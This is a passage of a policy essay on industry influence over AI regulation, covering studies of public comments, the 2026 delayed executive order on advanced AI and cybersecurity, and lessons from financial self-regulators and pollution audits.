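*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help people comment on regulations, includes a test of this kind. It covers American rulemaking in general, not just AI. The researchers had a language model sort 1,000 cases in which a comment matched one provision in a proposed rule and one in the final rule.

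| What happened after the comment | Share |
|---|---|
| The final rule used specific wording from the comment | 13.8% |
| The agency met the concern in its own words | 15.8% |
| The final rule covered the same topic, with no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| The agency rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

A human checker agreed with 80 percent of the cases in the first row, so a better estimate for borrowed wording is a little over one in ten. Borrowing was more common in provisions the agency added after the proposal (26 percent) than in ones it amended (about 11 percent). So comments sometimes change rules, but usually don't. These figures do not separate companies from other commenters, so they cannot show who benefits.

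*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on who influences agency rules, which has produced mixed findings. Early studies found little sign that business had more influence than others. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, with more data, found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Alexander Love's study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of an agency's references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments, especially from well-resourced groups, and then rejected them. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court.

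Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and counted the sources each one cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. This is evidence against the popular theory that companies capture agencies by overwhelming them with technical information, at least in public comments.

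The study cannot show whether companies got what they wanted, because many of the 40 proposals have not led to a regulation. It also leaves out companies' meetings and phone calls with officials. A company with good access to officials may not need to put much effort into a public comment.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared lobbying papers with the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of amendments to EU digital laws, in *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026). They traced eight major changes, and seven were close to the positions of large technology companies or their lobby groups, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026). This evidence is suggestive and more specific than a head count, but the two groups campaign against corporate lobbying and chose which changes to examine.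 A stronger test would start with a full list of companies' requests and count how many the Commission ignored. It would also check who else wanted each change. The delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, for example, had a second explanation, since the standards were late.

Officials sometimes make it impossible to compare what companies asked for with the final text. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote to guide the state's lawmakers, received more than 60 responses to its draft. Industry, universities and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The final report summarises the responses and explains the changes, but it does not name who asked for what, because the feedback form had promised privacy. The promise probably drew franker comments, but it also means readers cannot tell whether any one company influenced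 the text.

### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest recent case of technology figures affecting an AI rule took place over about twelve hours in May 2026. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity and briefed the leading companies on it.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), which relies on a leaked draft, reports that most of the order concerned the government's own defences. One section told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 90 days. The draft stated explicitly that it did not authorise any licensing requirement.

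On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in flight. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing sources, that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. On the phone with Trump, he warned that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice.

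No law on advisory committees or delegation applied to these calls. The Federal Advisory Committee Act did not apply because three people who telephone separately are not a group. Sacks co-chairs PCAST and Zuckerberg sits on it, so the act would have applied if PCAST had met and agreed on the same advice. The *VoteVets* ruling might help a plaintiff who could show that the three had agreed on a joint position and regularly advised the White House on it, but nobody has reported that. The private nondelegation doctrine did not apply because Trump made the decision himself.

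Ethics law did not clearly apply either. Musk had no government post, and section 208 could apply to Sacks and Zuckerberg only if their PCAST seats made them special government employees. A separate statute restricts some senior officials from lobbying their old office for a year after they leave, but it covers only contacts made on behalf of someone else, and there is no public evidence that Sacks was speaking for anyone but himself. Even if the companies had coordinated, antitrust law protects competitors who jointly petition the government.

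Trump signed a new version on 2 June, twelve days late. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences. The agencies must now consult the Commerce Secretary, whereas the draft named only the director of NIST. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), also cuts the maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14.

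Sacks was pleased with the 30 days, but BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former lawyer for the Vice President, thought Sacks had won a battle and "lost the war". Cooksey noted that the government still defines which models count, a practice the industry had complained about.

The four questions can be answered more fully for this case than for most. The callers are known, though only through unnamed sources, some of whom probably had a stake in the story. Of the callers' objections, only Sacks's is known. The text changed in one way that mattered. Causation is the hardest question to answer. One of Axios's sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and people in the industry had other complaints, for instance about the Treasury's leading role. Semafor reported that the callers succeeded partly because officials in the National Economic Council and the Vice President's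 office already agreed with them. The calls seem to have worked more by encouraging an already receptive administration than by buying policy.

It is also not obvious that the public lost. Ninety days would have given the government longer to find and fix weaknesses before hackers could use a model. But Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the scheme, doubted that the government had enough staff to review every model in that time, and developers could have refused to take part under either version. On this evidence, industry figures influenced the order, but their influence fell short of capture.

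Frazier and Rozenshtein worried more that voluntary testing had become the most the administration would consider. A week earlier, Kevin Hassett, who runs the National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the one for medicines, and the White House chief of staff had publicly rebuked him. If companies helped to defeat that idea, comparing drafts would not reveal their influence, because the idea never reached a draft. The experts in 2024 were worried about this kind of agenda-setting.

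Companies do not always get the rules they ask for. In September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk called for slower development, and Trump rejected the idea within two days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The largest labs also wanted a self-regulator, but the draft order for it stalled. At the end of the month, Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). So far, the executives who asked Trump for fewer limits have done better than those who asked for more, which suggests that his own preferences matter a good deal.

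### What older self-regulators show

A well-documented failure of self-regulation in finance involves the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry body that supervised its own members and became FINRA in 2007. In the early 1990s the NASD ran and policed the Nasdaq stock market, where prices moved in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense.

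Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Dealers in Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and Amgen immediately began quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, and the gap between buying and selling prices for those shares fell by nearly half. In 1996 the SEC concluded that dealers had too much influence over the NASD, which had failed to enforce its rules against them. The case meets all four parts of the test because the dealers had seats and influence, wanted lenient enforcement and got it, and investors paid more to trade as a result.

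FINRA's record is mixed. It missed Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, although its 2009 internal review found that several people had warned its predecessor. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru later found, using its public register, that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Around half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of these found work in the industry again within a year. This may reflect leniency towards the industry or the difficulty of policing hundreds of thousands of people. The SEC, a government agency, did no better with Stanford. Its inspector general found that staff had suspected fraud since 1997.

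Credit ratings offer cleaner evidence on who should pay. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before 1974, Moody's gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers, its ratings rose too, mainly for bonds that offered larger fees or carried more risk. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that ratings became more generous and less accurate as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share and competition increased. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

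This evidence applies fairly directly to the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, whom developers would choose and pay. The problem might be worse in the frontier market, since a verifier would have only a handful of possible customers and would depend on keeping each one. Under the bill, though, a lax verifier could lose its licence, a protection the bond market lacked before 2008.

The comparison with FINRA is looser. Christie and Schultz caught the dealers because share prices were public, but outsiders cannot look up an unreleased model's test results. Defaults also expose lenient bond ratings, while a lenient safety test may go unnoticed because it may cause no accident for years, or ever.

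### Expertise, rivals and captured governments

Officials may agree with companies simply because the companies know the subject and are right. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The finding that businesses cite less evidence counts only slightly against this explanation, because a developer's most useful knowledge comes from its own tests and engineers, and it may not cite anything when it passes that on.

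Companies also ask for rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both favoured the May order, and OpenAI was pushing for state laws at the same time. They may be acting partly out of self-interest, but the rules they ask for can still be good.

Rivals can also check one another, as chip makers and model developers do when their interests diverge. That check failed in May because rivals and campaigners could not answer an argument they didn't know about. An official said that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody", and the executives who wanted the order signed were on their way to the ceremony.

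Moving the job into government does not remove the problem either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House, argues that regulated firms often shape a government regulator's rules without any corruption. It adds that capture by those firms is not the only danger, since an established profession that AI threatens to replace might press the regulator to restrict AI in its field and call this safety. Ball is right that a public agency needs protection from influence as much as a private body does. But outsiders can use FOIA and the courts against a public agency, and they can seldom use them against a private body.

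### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Wei and colleagues recommended independent funding, more transparency, stronger ethics rules and more expertise inside government. These sensible suggestions came from interviews, and researchers have tested some of them in other fields.

Neutral funding has the strongest supporting evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a randomised trial with the state regulator. For some factories, the trial assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent did. The new auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and their factories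 cut pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show that the change in funding alone made the difference. Repeat measurements may have mattered as much, and smoke is easier to remeasure than an AI model's behaviour. For AI, the easiest lesson to apply is to have the government assign verifiers and developers pay into a common fund. This goes further than the FRONTIER Act but not as far as the design of Nguyen and colleagues, who want neutral funding for the specifications themselves.

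Disclosing conflicts of interest works unevenly. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. So a disclosure at the end of a policy paper is weak protection, though still better than none. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper and two colleagues, criticizes a prominent call for evidence-based AI rules for leaving out the industry ties of five of its 17 authors.

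Publishing conduct seems to have more effect. The Nasdaq dealers changed their prices within a day of the newspaper reports. For AI, the equivalent would be a public log of who contacted officials about a pending rule and what they asked for. If the White House had kept one in May, OpenAI and Anthropic might have made their own calls. A log would miss some conversations, and a President could refuse to keep one, but it would give researchers the half of the comparison they usually lack.

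There is much less evidence on whether public majorities on boards change the rules. After the Nasdaq scandal, the NASD agreed to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry, and FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but nobody can observe what FINRA would have done with a different board. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of their own. This is more likely in frontier AI because many of the people who understand the models have worked for a lab, own shares in one or hope to work for one.

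Studies disagree about whether officials who later move to industry favor it while in government. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied SEC lawyers and mostly found the opposite, that those who went on to private law firms had been tougher, perhaps to demonstrate their skill. An examiner who deals directly with a possible employer may be more tempted to show favor than a lawyer whose future employer wants a good litigator. An AI examiner who spends weeks inside one lab is more like the patent examiner, which is an argument for a waiting period before that lab may hire them. But a waiting period would make the job less attractive to people the government already struggles to recruit, and it would not have prevented Sacks's phone call.
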